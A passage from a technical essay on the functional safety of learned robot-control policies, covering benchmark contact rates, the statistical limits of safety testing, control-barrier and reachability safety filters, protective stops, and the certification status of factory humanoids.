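| Diffusion Policy | 9% | 17.4% | 9.5% | 12.0 cm |
| π0 | 19% | 20.7% | 8.8% | 9.5 cm |
| SmolVLA | 6% | 21.4% | 9.3% | 10.4 cm |
| Informed planner | 99% | 0% | 5.7% | 15.8 cm |

The most successful policy, π0, touched the person twice as often as ACT. The planner's record shows that the tasks were possible without contact. A policy that touches someone in a tenth of its episodes cannot replace the scanner, so no statistics are needed to reject the safety claim for these four policies.

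Even a better result would not give a rate of injuries per hour. Suppose a policy touches the person in 1% of episodes. If someone in the real cell gets in its way once an hour, it makes contact about once every 100 hours, which is 10,000 times the limit for PL d. If someone gets in its way once a year, the rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, just above the limit. The test can't show which frequency is closer to the real one, because its designers put a person in every episode.

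It is unclear whether the simulated encounters are harder or easier than real ones. HARP-Bench can time an interruption to begin as the gripper nears the object, which is worse timing than would usually occur by chance. But its simulated people follow scripts and never stumble or grab for a falling bracket. Its collision check detects only whether the shapes of the robot and person touch, so a brush against a sleeve counts the same as a blow to the head. Fan and colleagues caution that simulators that do calculate force smooth out short, sharp impacts.

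The number of episodes is also small. Even if all 3,700 episodes in one policy's test had been free of contact, they would show at 95% confidence only that contact happens in fewer than about one episode in 1,200. With one encounter an hour, showing PL d would take three million episodes without contact.

### The case against very low rates, and the replies

Software engineers debated whether testing can support a safety claim long before robots learned from data. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliners. It shows that if a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should see an even chance that it will run as long again before its first failure. The observer would therefore need to see about a billion failure-free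 hours to give even odds of a billion more.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, since the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one system, about twelve times as much testing lengthened the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. A good development process adds only modest confidence. If a method has produced ten adequate systems out of ten, an observer with no prior view of its success rate should put the chance that the eleventh is adequate at 11 in 12. Two versions of a program written by separate teams also tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail.

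PL d is a thousand times less demanding than the aircraft figure, and a big enough fleet could collect three million hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and stressed that they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can support, which depends on the system and the money available. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out demonstrating PL d for a learned policy by testing, though it would be expensive. The greater obstacle is making the hours representative.

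One reply is that an assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it. Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a self-driving car must cover without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. The classical method, which doesn't use prior belief, gives 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. For a robot with a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour and a design goal of 10⁻⁸, their formula gives about 760,000 hours for the assessor who is 90% sure and 5.2 million for the one who is 10% sure.

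However, the confident assessor needs a reason for that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the car's learned software is backed up by simpler safety systems, which don't use machine learning and which engineers can verify by established methods. An integrator who has removed the scanner cannot give that reason. Strigini (2025) adds in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare often turn out to be wrong.

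Near misses are another possible source of evidence because they happen far more often than injuries, but they help only if fewer near misses reliably mean fewer hits. In HARP-Bench, π0 spent less time within 10 centimetres of the person than Diffusion Policy did, but touched the person more often. The average closest approach was a better but imperfect guide to contact. Zhao and colleagues likewise accept using trends in how often human drivers take over from a self-driving car for planning, but not for safety decisions. A rise in near misses is a good reason to stop a robot, but a fall is only weak evidence that it is safe.

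Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that simulation can easily supply millions of hours of testing, but pointed out that this leaves doubt about the simulator and the method of deciding which runs failed. Deciding which runs failed is already a practical problem. In a preliminary comparison in *SafeCasa* (2026), safety scores calculated from the robot's recorded motion disagreed substantially with human judgements, partly because some collisions were visible in the video but not in the motion data. Simulation results also may not carry over to a real arm. Zhou and colleagues found that training a policy on simulated scenes with people raised its success on a real arm from 13% to 33% when a person did part of the job. When the person interrupted, the policy failed all 30 trials, as it had without that training.

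An engineer who loads a steel beam to three times its working load can infer a lot about how it behaves under smaller loads. Littlewood and Strigini argued that software usually has no such scale, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs. The same is true of a learned policy, which may cope with a crouching worker in a brown coat and still miss someone carrying a ladder. Deliberately hard cases are excellent for finding faults, but to estimate a failure rate from them, the integrator has to know how often each case occurs in the real cell and weight the results accordingly. This is hard when people come and go without a fixed pattern.

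Fleet data is the most promising reply because it comes from actual operation around people. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged approach in which a company starts with limited use and extends it as failure-free operation accumulates. With the scanner left on, a fleet of robots could do this without much risk. After three million hours in enough different factories, the company would have good evidence that the scanner and the policy together protect people, but its evidence about the policy alone would still rest on the reconstructed stops.

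### After retraining or a move

All of these hours belong to one version of the policy, so if engineers retrain it, the failure-free record describes a network that no longer runs the arm. Littlewood and Strigini noted that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a failure caused by it. A company that runs 1,000 robots and retrains monthly collects about 730,000 hours per version, enough for PL b at best. If it retrains weekly, it can reach PL a at most.

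Repeating the same training can produce policies with different safety rates. Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 three times to prefer the safer of two successful runs, changing only the random seed. The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8%. The best version reached 94.5%, and the other two averaged about 89%. All three improved on the original rate, but test results from one would not have been valid for another.

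Changing a policy's surroundings can matter as much as changing the policy. When Cui and colleagues rearranged the objects on a simulated table, the collision rate of π0.5 rose from 2.7% to 6.3%, while its success rate hardly changed. An integrator who looked only at completed tasks would have missed the increase in collisions.

Zhao and colleagues worked out how much of the old version's evidence can carry over when an assessor is only partly sure that the new version is no worse. In their example, the old version has already covered the 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% confidence it needs 19 million miles of its own, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the old version did. The new version needs more miles at 80% because the assessor began with 90% confidence in the old version's design but relies only on a comparison for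 the new one, and the old miles cannot remove the 20% doubt about that comparison.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a car that stays the same while the seasons change. If we are 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as about 120 summer ones. Weather and traffic statistics could support that confidence, but there is no comparable source for a retrained network. The paper leaves changes to the system itself for future work.

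Change control for a credited policy would therefore have to preserve everything the test hours depended on. This includes the network's parameters, the software that turns its output into motion, the cameras and their positions, the lighting, the gripper, the permitted instructions and the kinds of people who enter. A checksum can confirm that the parameters are unchanged, but somebody has to check the rest. A new lamp over the bin or a new shift of temporary workers would be a reason to recheck whether the earlier hours still apply.

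The integrator can avoid most of this by leaving the safety functions unchanged and giving the policy no credit in the safety case. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about cars. A car's overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while its learned software changes, provided that a separate safety system prevents most accidents.

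## Safety filters that override a learned policy

For a robot arm, the separate safety system can be a scanner that stops the arm whenever someone comes too close. A safety filter intervenes more selectively, checking the motion the policy proposes against a safety rule and replacing it with a safer one if it fails. In the usual design, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes it, the filter checks every action before the arm executes it and changes unsafe ones as little as possible.

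A safety filter is far easier to analyse than the policy it checks, because its rule may need only the arm's shape and braking ability and the positions of nearby objects. A safety case that relies on the filter holds only if the filter protects people whatever the policy commands, including random motion.

### Control barrier functions

Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that the software calculates from the positions of the arm and its surroundings. It is positive when the arm is safe and zero at the limit of safety. In the simplest version, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a margin. The safe set is all the arm positions where h is zero or more.

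Checking h alone is not enough, because an arm can be in the safe set and still be moving too fast to stop in time. The filter therefore limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how early the arm has to slow down. If α is 2 per second, the arm may approach the margin at up to 1 metre per second when it is half a metre away and 0.2 metres per second when it is 10 centimetres away. It may not move any closer once it is at the margin. An arm that obeys this rule keeps its distance h from the margin at or above h₀e^(−αt), where h₀ is the starting distance, so h never reaches zero.

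The filter then computes the command closest to the policy's that obeys this limit. Suppose the gripper is 20 centimetres from the margin around a pallet, and the policy commands 0.8 metres per second towards it and 0.3 sideways. The limit is 0.4 metres per second, so the filter halves the forward speed and keeps the sideways speed unchanged. On a real arm, each protected point adds its own limit on the joint speeds, and a standard optimisation method called quadratic programming finds the smallest change that satisfies them all.

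The obstacle's movement also changes h. If a worker walks towards the gripper at 1.6 metres per second when h is 20 centimetres, the rule requires the gripper to back away at 1.2 metres per second. If a pillar blocks the arm's retreat, there may be no command that satisfies the rule. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a filter that executes the policy's original command in that situation. A filter that protects people should stop the arm instead.

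A safety filter can also leave a robot stuck. In simulations reported in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many paths ended at the edge of an obstacle instead of at the goal. A stuck arm is harmless in itself, but it gives someone a reason to enter the cell.

The rule also requires the arm to be able to slow down as fast as the limit tightens. One metre from the margin, the rule permits 2 metres per second. The bracket arm brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it can stop from that speed in 0.8 metres. With four tangled brackets in the gripper, it brakes at only 1.5 metres per second squared, needs 1.33 metres and hits the obstacle. The integrator therefore has to choose α, or cap the speed, for the heaviest load.

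### A stopping path kept ready

A reachability shield deals with braking by checking a complete stop at every step. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed several of these shields for arms that work near people. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, the group presents the SARA shield, which builds on an earlier version that permits no contact. The earlier version repeats this cycle:

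1. The shield takes the next short piece of the intended motion and adds a path that brings the arm to a stop from there.
2. It calculates all the space the arm could occupy on the way, allowing for errors in following the path. It also calculates all the space a person's body could reach in that time, allowing for sensor error and delay.
3. If the two spaces never overlap before the arm stops, the arm executes the next piece. If they do overlap, the arm follows the stopping path that passed the previous check.

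The proof is by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which is safe. At every later step it has either a newly checked stopping path or the previous one, so it can always stop before it hits anybody. The proof does not depend on how the policy chose the motion. In effect, the shield recalculates the separation distance many times a second for the path the arm is taking.

The SARA shield also lets the arm continue when contact is possible but would be gentle enough. It works out whether the arm could trap a body part against a surface, then compares the arm's kinetic energy with a limit that depends on the body part and the shape of the tool. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.02 joules if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 joules if it could not. For the bracket arm, which has an effective mass of 13 kilograms, these limits correspond to speeds of about 6 and 24 centimetres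 per second. The researchers based the sharp-edge limits on the assumption that human skin behaves like dew claws, which is a weak basis for allowing a steel edge to touch a worker.

To measure how much different safety methods reduced production, the researchers recorded six people stacking blocks, driving screws and doing other jobs around a stationary arm. They then simulated how much of its normal path the arm would have completed under each method. It completed 6.8% when it stopped whenever someone came within 1.17 metres of its base, 59.2% with the shield that permits no contact, and 92.6% with the SARA shield. On a real arm with a person working beside it, the two shields reached 55.9% and 93.7% respectively.

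The group also measured forces in 100 clamping tests, and none exceeded the limits. The researchers had entered the body part's position by hand, so these tests checked how the arm slows down but not how the system detects people.

People could easily break the conditions of the guarantee. It assumes that no body part approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second, but the ISO calculation uses 2.0 for hands at close range. It also assumes that people don't move into a harmful contact themselves. If a worker reaches at 0.5 metres per second towards an edge approaching at 0.24, they meet at about three times the speed the energy limit allows for. The shield limits only the first impact, so a separate reaction is needed to stop the arm from continuing to press.

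### VLPSA: steering round obstacles

The distance to one pallet is easy to calculate, but there is no simple formula for the barrier function h around a cluttered table. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology (2026) calculate h from sensor data. Their software divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation in the free space, with the value set to zero on every obstacle's surface. The solution is smooth, positive in free space and falls to zero at each obstacle, as a barrier function requires.

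The filter applies the rule to several hundred points spread over the arm. When the gripper picks up an object, the software adds points around it. The software also expands the obstacles slightly to cover the gaps between points. A one-centimetre grid over the whole workspace would take about a quarter of a second per update, so the software uses a three-centimetre grid with a finer one around the task. Each update then takes 8.5 milliseconds.

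Wilkinson and colleagues tested the filter with the VLA π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target or in the arm's way. Each method had 1,600 attempts. They also re-ran VLSA, an earlier filter that fits a rounded shape around one obstacle and keeps only the gripper away from it. A vision-language model normally picks that obstacle, but here the researchers supplied the correct one.

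| | Avoided collision | Completed task | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points on the held object | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had about a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, so the two completed tasks safely at about the same rate. On the tasks that varied the instruction, VLSA completed 77% safely and VLPSA 53%. The third row shows how much protection depends on what the arm is holding, which a filter designed around the bare arm would not account for.

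Some of VLPSA's failures were harmless. The policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching, or failed to plan a long detour that it needed. The collisions are more worrying for a safety case, because they happened in 8.8% of attempts, about 140 times, even though the simulated sensors had no noise. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute them to obstacles the sensors did not detect, objects that slipped in the gripper, and the simulator's handling of contact, which could make the arm deviate from its commanded speed.

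The filter was then tested on a Franka FR3 arm running π0.5, which had been trained on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none with obstacles in the way. Two laser sensors and two stereo cameras supplied the map. On a cluttered table, the arm hit several objects without the filter and none with it. In another trial, the arm put the banana in the bowl twice while a person and a ball kept getting in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. No success rate over repeated trials is reported, so the tests show that the system works on a real arm but not how often it fails.

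In the real setup, a trained object detector draws boxes around the banana and the bowl, and the software clears those areas of the map. Otherwise the filter would treat the banana as an obstacle and forbid every grasp. If a worker's fingers were inside a box, the software would presumably clear them too. In the bracket cell, someone reaching for the same bracket as the robot would then lose the filter's protection at the point of contact.

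### Braking or steering

VLPSA raised π0.5's overall success rate, but Römer and colleagues found that steering severely degraded a policy's performance. In their simulations, the policy succeeded in 4% of trials when a barrier function filter corrected its commands, against 69% when their own method braked along the planned path. Steering pushed the arm into positions that the demonstrations had not covered, as it had in their sorting task.

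One filter first turns a whole chunk of the policy's commands into a single smooth path that respects the arm's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). It then checks a stopping path up to 1,000 times a second and slows the arm without leaving the planned route. Keeping the chunk together matters, because a version that planned a separate motion for each command succeeded in 41% of trials. On a real arm, the braking filter hardly changed the success rate in any of three tasks near people, including taking a block from someone's hand and putting a fork into a mouth. The feeding trials counted in the results used a printed face with a cut-out mouth.

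The obstacles explain much of the difference between the two results. A person usually moves away, so an arm that waits can finish its task, but an arm that only brakes will wait forever if a crate is in front of the bin. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved this case. VLPSA also treats each chunk as a path and tries to return to it after a detour, which may limit the damage from steering.

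Another remedy, from *Intervention-Robust VLA*, is to collect more varied demonstrations so that the training data covers the states a filter pushes the robot into. *X-Safe* (2026) keeps the arm moving with a fallback that backs away from collisions, because stopping tends to hurt performance. Its guarantee is probabilistic and covers only obstacles that barely move.

Braking protects people in a robot cell better than steering around them. A filter that only slows the arm keeps it on the path the policy planned, while one that steers can avoid one worker and hit another. If a crate blocks the arm, the integrator can move it, or let the policy or a planner find a new route that the braking filter then checks. Braking assumes that standstill is safe, which is not true of every robot.

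### What the guarantees depend on

The proofs are mathematically sound, but they depend on assumptions about the sensors, the arm and the computer. The table lists the main assumptions and the parts of each that can already have a performance level.

| The proof assumes that | It fails if | What can have a performance level now |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors never show more free space than there is | Pallets hide a worker | Scanners and certified cameras that detect people, but not a general map of obstacles |
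| The arm follows the corrected command | A heavy load weakens the brakes | Functions that limit speed, position and stopping time |
| The filter covers the whole arm and its load | A bracket slips and sticks out of the gripper | No safety function, though an integrator can allow for the worst grasp |
| Every check finishes in time | The computer stalls | A timer in the safety controller that stops the arm |

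The sensor assumption is the hardest to meet. Agarwal and Raghunathan tested a filter against simulated objects moving at 5 centimetres per second, less than a thirtieth of the speed a worker's hand can reach. In one condition, the learned policy π0.5 disturbed the object in 46% of attempts without the filter and 22% with it. Giving the filter the object's exact shape and movement lowered the figure only to 18%, so better perception would not have prevented most of the remaining disturbances. The filter does not cover the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how the joints will move. On a small real arm, the filter cut contacts from 11 in 16 attempts to 3 in 16.

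Agarwal and Raghunathan's guarantee requires a stationary hazard, exact measurements and continuous control. The real system has none of these, so they treat the drop in collisions as an experimental result.

VLPSA solves its equation 40 times a second on the real arm, so a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 4 centimetres between updates, and farther before the arm reacts. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can handle only obstacles below a certain speed. Their timing tests ran on a PC graphics card, which has no safety performance level.

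### Can an integrator credit a filter yet?

None of these filters has a performance level as a whole, because performance levels apply to a function running on particular hardware. A proof shows that the design is correct if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't make a processor less likely to fail or a camera more likely to detect a crouching worker. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* calls the SARA shield "certifiable" because it accounts for delays and uses formal methods. The algorithm may be certifiable, but the experiments used a laboratory motion-tracking system to locate people.

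Computer-checked proofs can remove another kind of error, a mismatch between the mathematics and the program. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor, written in the proof language Lean, for robots that work with people. The proofs apply to the program that runs, and they show that the monitor never lets an unsafe action continue and intervenes no more than necessary. The monitor still depends on correct information about the risk, and its developers have not yet run it on a physical robot.

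An integrator should therefore not rely on any of these filters to protect people where the cell needs PL d. The bracket cell can still use a filter inside certified limits. A scanner and the arm's own safety functions enforce the separation distance, while the filter slows the arm earlier and keeps it from damaging the fixture. The integrator validates the cell with the filter switched off, as it would for a policy that has learned to avoid people.

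A braking shield is the best candidate for later credit in a safety case. It needs people's positions, the arm's braking data and a short calculation, which took about 0.4 milliseconds for the SARA shield. An integrator could run that calculation on two independent processors that stop the arm if they disagree, and take the positions from a certified sensor. The shield would also have to work for arbitrary commands, because a test with π0.5 measures the policy and the filter together, and retraining the policy may change the result. VLPSA is much further from receiving credit because it needs a trustworthy map of everything on the table.

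### Separate guardrails or learned safety

Even a perfect filter enforces only the rules its designers gave it. Researchers disagree about how much of a robot's safety can be separated from what it learns.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that a separate layer must check every command before it reaches the motors, and that the policy must be unable to bypass it. Training can make a policy's typical behaviour safer, but training data rarely contain catastrophes, and training alone provides nothing to stop the arm when the policy meets a situation it has not learned. The guardrail should share no parameters or training objective with the policy, so that the two don't make the same mistakes.

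*ActSafeGuard* (2026) set position limits from the smallest and largest values in the training demonstrations, so every demonstration obeyed them. After training, π0.5 stayed within the limits in only 51% of steps on average across four simulated tasks, and a second model did so in 23%. Because the limits fit the data so tightly, many of the breaches may have been small and harmless. Even so, a policy can't be relied on to obey limits just because all its training demonstrations did.

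Critics of purely geometric filters point to hazards that depend on context. *CRA* (2026) notes that these filters usually treat objects alike, whatever risk they pose. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, list failures such as spilling a liquid, destabilising a stack or putting something heavy on a fragile surface, which are "not naturally reducible to a fixed distance metric". They train a network to estimate whether an action will eventually break a rule written in ordinary language. If the network rates an action as unsafe, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that the network rates as safe.

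Tabbara and colleagues found that this approach reduced violations and partly carried over to rules the network had not seen. But when the filter works from images, it takes its input from π0.5's image and language encoder. If it guards a π0.5 policy, the filter and the policy could therefore misread a scene in the same way, a dependence that Kim and colleagues warn against.

*CrossSafe* (2026) trains one learned filter for several robots, but it offers no formal guarantee and reports that collision rates remain relatively high. Many learned filters judge safety from a compressed internal description of the scene. A safe and an unsafe scene can have the same description, and the filter then has to treat them the same way (*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, 2026). If the filter also learns to predict what will happen next, errors in its predictions carry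 over into its safety estimates (*When World Models Lie*, 2026).

Kim and colleagues accept the critics' main point and say that a geometric filter cannot detect the danger of handing someone a knife. They propose two checks: one that assesses whether the robot's plan makes sense and one that enforces physical limits on each command. In their example, a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot while it still held the pan. If the first check instead raises the minimum distance from the child that the second enforces, from 0.3 metres to one metre, the robot can slow down, take another route and put the pan down. Kim and colleagues concede that the first check may itself need a large model that shares training data, and therefore blind spots, with the policy.

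A learned model should not make the final decision on a motion when people need protection, though this is disputed. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) shows a workable division of tasks. A vision-language model decides whether to reject a task and names pairs of objects that must stay apart, and a conventional filter enforces the distances. If the model can only add restrictions to limits that already protect people, most of its mistakes waste production time. The errors reported in the paper include rejecting harmless tasks. The model's mistakes are more serious where its restrictions are the only protection, or where an extra restriction stops the arm while it is holding something hot.

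How much context a robot cell needs depends on how open its task is. Engineers can often describe a known hazard geometrically. For example, *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) studies a filter that uses the layout of the cell to keep a VLA-controlled arm from bridging a battery's two terminals. The bracket cell has a short list of objects and instructions, so its integrator can write the rules by hand instead of using a learned model. A VLA that accepts any instruction would need a model to recognise hazards nobody listed, and no one yet knows how to show that such a model reaches PL d.

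## When stopping the robot is not safe

A safety filter that brakes the arm, like every protective stop described so far, protects people only if the robot is harmless once it has stopped. A machine's safe state is the condition in which it can no longer hurt anyone, and designers usually assume that this is standstill. IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three ways of stopping a machine.

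- **Category 0:** the controls cut power to the motors at once. On an ordinary arm, spring-loaded brakes then clamp the joints.
- **Category 1:** the motors bring the machine to rest under control, and then the power goes off.
- **Category 2:** the motors bring the machine to rest and the power stays on, as at a loading station with monitored standstill.

The fence and speed and separation monitoring both rely on cutting power. Without power, an arm bolted to the floor can't start moving whatever its software commands, and it needs no energy or computation to stay still. The distances for light curtains and for separation monitoring are calculated to give the arm time to stop, on the assumption that the person is safe once it has. A category 2 stop also relies on cutting power, because the safety controller can still do so if the arm moves.

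### Trapped hands, raised loads and shared parts

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that stopping a robot midway through an action can itself create risks. This is already true of ordinary robot arms.

Suppose the bracket arm traps a hand against the fixture while moving at 100 millimetres per second. If a controlled stop takes a tenth of a second, the motors push the arm another 5 millimetres. With ISO's stiffness value for the hand, that produces about 375 newtons, while the limit for a trapped hand is 140. If the controls cut the power at once, only the arm's momentum drives it into the hand, and the two-mass model gives about 100 newtons. But the brakes lock with the hand still underneath, and an arm without power can't back off. Colleagues need a way to move the arm manually, and releasing a brake may let it sink further. A short retreat before the power goes off would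 be better for the hand, but the software that chooses its direction would then be part of the safety function.

If a stop cuts power while an arm is holding a load overhead, the brakes hold the arm, but an electromagnetic gripper drops the load immediately. Spring-closed jaws or a separate power supply for the gripper prevent this. A vacuum gripper with an air reservoir may hold the load for a few minutes, so its safe state has a time limit, and someone has to lower the load before the grip fails.

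Two arms carrying one part have to stop together. If both move at half a metre per second and one stops in 0.2 seconds while the other takes 0.4, the first travels 5 centimetres before stopping and the second 10. The part then has to bend or slip out of a gripper. The integrator can link the two safety controllers so that a stop on either arm brakes both along matched paths before the power goes off.

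These problems have conventional solutions because the arms hold themselves up without power, but a two-legged robot can fall. If a 65-kilogram humanoid loses power in mid-step and its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 510 joules, roughly 25 times the energy of a bracket dropped from a metre.

### A protective stop for a walking robot

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a cell that Siemens researchers built to find out how much of a conventional protective stop still works with a walking robot. The robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, walked between two stations beside a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre space, picking up and dropping a one-inch cube. The conveyor closed off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain guarded the open side.

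The curtain and an emergency stop button sent signals to a safety PLC, an industrial computer built to run safety functions. The PLC sent the stop command by radio, using a protocol that detects lost or corrupted messages. An ordinary Linux computer on the robot received the command and had the walking controller bring the robot to a balanced standstill. After every stop, an operator had to press reset before the robot could move again. The robot also had a laser sensor that stopped it near obstacles, but the researchers did not rely on this function in the safety argument.

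To show what certification normally involves, the researchers took failure rates from a Siemens example of a conventional emergency stop. They had not yet calculated rates for their own curtain and PLC.

| Part of the stop | Conventional emergency stop | Dangerous failures per hour | G1 cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.91 × 10⁻⁹ | Light curtain and button |
| Evaluation | Safety PLC with its inputs and outputs | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | Safety PLC |
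| Reaction | Two switches that cut motor power | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | Radio link, robot's computer and balancing policy (no figure) |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | No figure |

The conventional cell's total is one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years, well within the limit for PL e. The G1 cell has no total because nobody knows how often the robot would fail to stop and stay upright. Its balancing policy is proprietary and has no established failure rate, and there is no figure for the share of its own faults it detects. The policy runs on a Linux computer that isn't safety-rated. A better computer would reduce hardware failures, but the policy could still make mistakes.

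The robot also accounts for most of the stopping time.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 ms |
| Safety input passes on the signal | 4–10 ms |
| Safety PLC completes a cycle | 15–40 ms |
| Radio link delivers the command | 30–39 ms, with a timeout at 192 ms |
| Robot's computer processes it | 5–20 ms |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300–1,000 ms |

The reported worst case is about 1.1 seconds. That figure seems to include only 39 milliseconds for the radio link, and with the full timeout the total is nearer 1.3 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres in 1.3 seconds. If the robot is also walking towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second, it covers another 0.6 metres, so the curtain would have to stand well outside a workspace this small.

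Braking too sharply can tip a walking robot over. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it usually has to finish the step first. The separation distance therefore has to allow for a stop that begins at the worst moment of the stride.

The researchers tested the loss of the radio link in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With so few trials, the true rate of falls in such stops could still be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence. Tests of the stopping distance at different speeds are still to come.

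The study tentatively compares the robot's stop to category 1. Category 2 seems a better fit unless the robot later sits down and switches off, because the motors must keep working while it stands.

### When balance becomes a safety function

Developers commonly train balancing controllers in simulation, and a robot that relies on one would fall if the controller's outputs were random. A fence can still protect a forklift driver outside if it is strong enough and far enough from the robot to contain the fall. A technician who opens the gate has less protection, because the robot stays upright only while its controller works. The controller is therefore part of the protective stop, even in a fenced cell.

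The software that chooses which cube to pick up can remain controlled equipment if a separate controller handles balance and the software can't interfere with that controller. Some humanoids use a single network for the whole body, so an integrator can't separate balance from the task and must revisit the safety case after every retraining.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied when a G1 can stop safely. Their team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, includes three of the researchers behind the light curtain cell. They trained a fallback controller to bring the robot to an upright stance with its arms in a default posture. They then recorded the real robot carrying objects from a conveyor, replayed moments from those recordings in simulation and triggered the fallback at each one.

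Simulated stops at evenly sampled moments ended in a collision or a fall about 35% of the time. Most of these were collisions, in which the legs stood still while the arms hit something on their way to the default posture, mostly during picking and placing. If a stop moves the arms, they could also hit a worker standing at the conveyor.

Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict these outcomes, so that the robot could stop before it reached a position from which stopping was dangerous. On five new recordings from the real robot, the network identified 94.1% of the unsafe moments and 70.0% of the safe ones. The remaining 30% of safe moments would have caused unnecessary stops. In a separate simulated test, more friction between the feet and the floor reduced the share of unsafe moments it identified from 88.8% to 74.7%, so a new floor covering could invalidate the earlier results.

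With a stricter threshold, the network caught 99.4% of unsafe moments in simulation, and Sun and colleagues argue that exceeding 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, the counterpart of PL d in a related standard. The argument doesn't hold for a cell where stops are frequent. If a stop command arrives at an unsafe moment once every 100 hours, a network that misses 0.6% of such moments would fail about once in 17,000 hours, about 60 times as often as PL d allows. The 99.4% figure also leaves out the hardware and its redundancy. The later Siemens study describes the network's output more cautiously, as a probabilistic confidence rather than a guarantee that an assessor could certify.

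### Where factory humanoids work now

The best-documented factory humanoid is Agility Robotics' Digit. *Built for the Real World*, a report by the company, says every deployed Digit works behind physical barriers. An earlier version had an external safety controller and would fall if communication failed. The company then put a safety PLC on the robot and added a category 1 stop. It says the PLC's safety functions meet PL d, but that rating doesn't establish how reliably the robot balances while stopping.

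*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Agility was operating in nine customer facilities and had logged more than 65,000 hours. Those hours are useful evidence about jams and breakdowns, but they give little evidence about working among people, because barriers kept people away. They are also about 2% of the three million hours that a test for PL d would need.

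In the same month, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. The robot detects people and can steer around them, stop or sit down. A promotional video shows it dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). Agility plans to ship it in 2027, and a partner, FORT Robotics, is supplying a handheld stop control and sensing from outside the robot (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

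These are descriptions of a design, so to support a safety case Agility would also need to publish how often the detector misses people, how long the robot takes to sit from each phase of its stride, and how often it falls while sitting down. A speaker in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* says "we have solved it" about working safely near people, but gives no such figures.

Certification announcements need the same care. Agility Robotics reports that a test laboratory recognised by OSHA approved Digit on one customer's production line, which is evidence about that installation. Digit 5 detects people with a computer from the chip maker Nvidia. According to Controls, Drives & Automation, the certification company TÜV Rheinland is inspecting that computer for "functional safety certification readiness", a stage before certification. Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds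 Agility Digit as first adopter* reports that Agility also intends to have its software and computing systems inspected against standards including ISO 13849 and TR 5469. TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements.

### A standard for robots that balance

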